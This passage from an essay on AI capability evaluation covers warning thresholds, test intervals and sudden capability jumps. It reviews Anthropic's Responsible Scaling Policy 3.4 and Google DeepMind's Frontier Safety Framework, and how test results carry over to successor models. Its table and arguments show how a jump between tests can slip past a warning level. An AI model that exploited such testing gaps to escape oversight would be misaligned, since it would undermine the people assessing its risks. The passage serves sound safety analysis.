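How far the warning level must be below the dangerous level depends on how fast models improve. If an ability doubles every four months and the company tests every six, the ability grows 2.8-fold between tests, so the warning level can be at most 35% of the dangerous level. If progress becomes twice as fast, the ability grows eightfold between tests. A model just under the warning level at one test would then reach the dangerous level after three months and be at almost three times that level by the next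 test. Such a speedup is plausible, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

A warning level can work even if a model's limits are sudden. In the next table, the dangerous task has difficulty 10 and an easier warning task has difficulty 8. The midpoint of the model's curve rises by one from each test to the next.

| Midpoint at the time of the test | Success on warning task, k = 1 | Success on dangerous task, k = 1 | Success on warning task, k = 10 | Success on dangerous task, k = 10 |
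|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 50% | 12% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 50% | over 99.9% | 50% |

With a steepness of 10, testing the dangerous task itself gives no warning. Testing the easier task does, because the model passes it almost every time while still failing the dangerous one. But a jump in the midpoint between two tests can remove that warning. If the midpoint goes from 7 to 10, the sharp system fails both tasks at one test and can do the dangerous one half the time at the next.

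Such a jump could happen if a small improvement supplies the one step a model was missing, or if an ability emerges suddenly with scale, though researchers dispute whether this happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". People can also make a model more capable after the test by giving it better tools. Google DeepMind says in the 2025 version of its framework that it tries to give models such tools during testing.

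That version also describes an "alert threshold", which signals that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes its safety buffer look too small. This addresses the problem of acceleration in principle, but the passage doesn't specify the buffer's size. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, welcomes them but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

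Anthropic used to state its margins in figures. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company set the interval between full assessments at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements after training. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. The same revision dropped a sixfold buffer, which would have covered a fourfold increase if it was also measured in effective compute. The company explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict exactly how large a buffer it needed.

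Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains neither figure. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days after Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the company has already analysed. For the automation of AI research, it replaces a warning level with a forecast. The threshold is crossed if the company observes "or expects" progress at twice the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible. Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as would take two at the earlier rate, so a ninefold yearly gain would have to become an 81-fold one.

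Checking this threshold doesn't require a test that the model nearly fails, and such tests are getting scarce. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, so they no longer show where a model's limit lies. The rate of progress is also hard to measure. A doubling lies well inside the interval that METR gave for Anthropic's speed-up.

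Critics object that flexible rules bind a company less. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the right protections in place before a model reached the next level. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the new version rests on trust, since the company can change it at any time. A fixed number is of little use if no test can measure it, but a company that judges its own case after seeing the results can talk itself into going ahead. External review can reduce that danger, and version 3.4 requires it in two cases. One is when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The other is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, requests a review, though that review may stay private.

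### When the map goes out of date

An obvious objection to careful testing is that the results go out of date. A tester may spend months finding out where a model fails, and its successor may then fail on different tasks, perhaps ones that users had learned to trust the old model with.

However, much of the work carries over to a new model. Zhou and colleagues' ratings describe the questions and don't depend on the model, so a tester only has to run the questions again and refit the curves. They also made a smaller set of questions that gives nearly the same profiles, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose a small test set that costs less to run. The six models that Prunty and colleagues tested had similar profiles, which suggests that weak spots can also persist from model to model. To catch new errors, a tester can rerun tasks that the previous version passed. If the new version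 passes all of 300 such tasks chosen at random, it probably fails fewer than 1% of the tasks the previous version passed.

The scales will need extending because models are reaching the top. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of instructions that would spread questions now rated 5 or above over levels 5 to 10 and leave the lower ratings unchanged.

Morris and colleagues raise a second objection, that information about jaggedness may confuse users. It easily could, since a reader might well assume that a model with an ability of 4 on Zhou and colleagues' scales can solve every question at level 4, when the score means it solves half of them. Morris and colleagues reply that teaching people about AI and designing better interfaces may solve this. They suggest that a model could decline a task in a weak area and recommend another model, or that software could pass profiles to AI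 agents that choose among models. They don't test these ideas on users, and the debugging exercise in *To Err Is AI!* shows that teaching people about an AI's mistakes doesn't always help.

Users may not need to see the profile. Someone handing over a task mainly wants to know how likely the model is to succeed, and a predictor based on the task's rated demands can estimate that as a single percentage. The percentage would be least reliable for unfamiliar kinds of work, so it should come with a note on how closely the task resembles those in the test.
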